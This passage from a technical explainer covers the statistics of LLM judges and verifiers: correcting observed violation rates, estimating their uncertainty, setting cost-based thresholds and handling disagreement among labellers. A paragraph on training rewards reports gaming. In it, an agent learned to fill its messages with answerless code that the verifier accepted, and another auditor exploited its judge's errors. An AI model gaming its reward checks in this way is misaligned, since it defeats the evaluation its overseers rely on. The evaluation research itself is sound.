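The plain judge's reports of failure were mostly correct, but its main weakness was that it missed a third of the failures. A reader who mistakes its 0.53 for the precision of its violation reports might add a second check of those reports, which would not find the missed failures.

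The comparison uses tasks designed to have a single correct set of actions, which favours the structured verifier. The verifier rejects an agent that sends the right message through a different app from the one in the reference, so it would probably raise more false alarms on tasks with several acceptable solutions.

### Correcting an observed violation rate

Sometimes the question is how often a system breaks a rule, not which reports are genuine. If a check has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and the true violation rate is θ, it reports violations at the rate

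p = r θ + f (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

The first check in the example reports 11.6% of cases. The correction gives (0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

Researchers now apply the formula to LLM judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether criticisms from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly matched 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so r = 0.871 and f = 0.032. The formula then corrects an observed share of 10% to 8.1% and one of 40% to 43.8%, but leaves a share of about 20% unchanged because the two kinds of error cancel out.

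*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern is general. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is low, and too low when the true rate is high. Because violations are usually rare, a raw count of reports will usually overstate how many there are.

Lee and colleagues also give the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If the judge has assessed n cases, and people have labelled m₀ clean cases and m₁ violations to measure its error rates, the variance is approximately

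[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

For the first check in the example, with 1,000 cases and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the estimate of 2% is compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, so labelling more clean cases helps most when violations are rare. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample, for example ten cases of each kind, before deciding how to divide the remaining labels.

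The judge may not be worth using for this purpose. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen cases and ignored the judge, the standard error would be only 1.0 point. Adding the second check brings the standard error of the corrected rate down to about 1.3 points with the same 200 labels, because the two checks together report just 1% of clean cases.

### When the correction fails

The formula needs a check that is better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as r > f. If r and f are equal, the check reports clean cases as often as violations, and the formula divides by zero.

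A check that only just meets the condition isn't much use either. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), earlier statistical work showed that the variance grows with 1/J², where J is r − f. For the judge of the flight-booking agent, J was only about 0.17, so the correction would multiply any error in the observed rate by almost six.

Too few labels can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether the items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For a catalogue of films, people had found only three items that didn't exist, so one of the judge's error rates was estimated from those three cases. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, but the true rate may not be zero.

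The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, p was 0, so the formula gave an estimate of zero or less whatever error rates the researchers assumed. *Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. The researchers had measured the judge's recall for patterns of defects, but the formula needed its recall for single conversation turns, so they treat their other corrected rates as rough illustrations.

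Even with enough labels, the correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled cases as in the cases the team applies it to. If a judge makes more mistakes on long conversations, the team needs separate error rates for long and short ones. The total can also be nearly correct when many verdicts are wrong. The catalogue judge made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which changed the overall rate by only four percentage points. The corrected rate doesn't show which reports are false, so it can't replace the second check.

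The same idea applies to rewards in training. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 when a judge reports a violation and 0 otherwise. If the judge reports a fraction r of genuine violations and a fraction f of clean cases, replacing the 1 with (1 − f)/(r − f) and the 0 with −f/(r − f) makes the average reward exactly 1 for a genuine violation and 0 for a clean case. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the two rewards are 1.125 and −0.125.

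This correction may achieve little in practice. If the judge checks a single rule, the correction shifts and scales all rewards in the same way, so the same message in a group still earns the most. The correction also assumes that f stays constant, but a model in training can learn to produce cases that the judge gets wrong, as the booking agent's auditor did. In early experiments with the ARE verifier as a reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with complicated code that contained no answer, and the language model in the verifier accepted them. The researchers solved this by adding a check of the messages' style to the verifier rather than by correcting the rewards.

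### How costs set the threshold

A team still has to decide how sure it must be before it acts on a report. Let A be the cost of acting on a false report and D the cost of dismissing a genuine one. If q is the probability that the report is genuine, acting costs (1 − q)A on average and dismissing costs qD. Acting is cheaper if

q > A / (A + D).

If a false alarm costs €300 and a false dismissal €3,000, the threshold is about 9%. If the false alarm costs €30 instead, the threshold falls to about 1%. The scoring of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* leads to a much higher threshold, 93.75%, because it penalizes a wrong result much more than no result.

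The same costs determine how strict the second check should be. The table compares the check from the example with a more lenient one, which keeps 99% of genuine reports and 40% of false ones. The totals are the cost of wrong decisions about the 116 reports, assuming each false dismissal costs €3,000. They exclude the cost of the check.

| Cost of a false alarm | No second check | Keeps 95% of genuine and 10% of false reports | Keeps 99% of genuine and 40% of false reports |
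|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | €29,400 | €5,640 | €12,300 |
| €30 | €2,940 | €2,994 | €1,716 |

The stricter check is clearly better when false alarms are expensive, but slightly worse than having no second check when they are cheap. In the cheap case, it saves €2,646 in false alarms but loses €2,700 through the genuine violations it dismisses. A team that chose its check by precision alone would miss this, because the stricter check raises precision from 15.5% to 64%.

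These costs are usually guesses, and the cost of a missed violation can be very hard to estimate, so it helps to calculate the cost ratio at which the decision changes. Here the lenient check becomes better when a false dismissal costs more than about 41 times as much as a false alarm. People can often agree on whether the true ratio is above or below that, even if they can't agree on an amount in euros.

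### When the people who label disagree

All of these figures depend on treating somebody's labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Reviewers make mistakes, which can make a good check look bad.

Suppose a second check confirms exactly the 18 genuine reports in the example, but the reviewers mislabel 5% of both the genuine and the false reports. They then label about 17 of the genuine reports and five of the 98 false ones as genuine, 22 in total. Measured against these labels, the check has a precision of 95% but a recall of only 78%, so it seems to dismiss more than a fifth of all genuine violations even though it dismissed none.

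Reviewers' mistakes can also make a check look more accurate than it is. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed reviewers the judge's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this pulls labels towards the verdict, so the measured agreement between the judge and the labels is probably too high.

Even labels that come from a computer can depend on a convention. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 scored the same set of answers from the main track twice. The first time, a counterexample had to violate the requirement exactly in their own environment. The second time, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. The number of incorrect results rose from 62 to 495, because more counterexamples counted as valid and each one contradicted any tool that had claimed there was no violation. Most of the increase came from SobolBox,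 which samples inputs and doesn't prove its claims.

A team can show how much its figures depend on the labels by having two people label the sample separately and calculating precision and recall from each set. For example, two people who reviewed agent runs for Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme at first disagreed on three of the 30 runs. With that much disagreement, a difference of two or three percentage points between two checks means very little.

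Cases the reviewers can't decide should stay in the calculation. If they judge 15 of 27 confirmed reports genuine, eight false and four undecidable, the precision is between 15/27 and 19/27, or 56% and 70%. Leaving out the four would give 15/23, or 65%, without showing how much the result depends on them.
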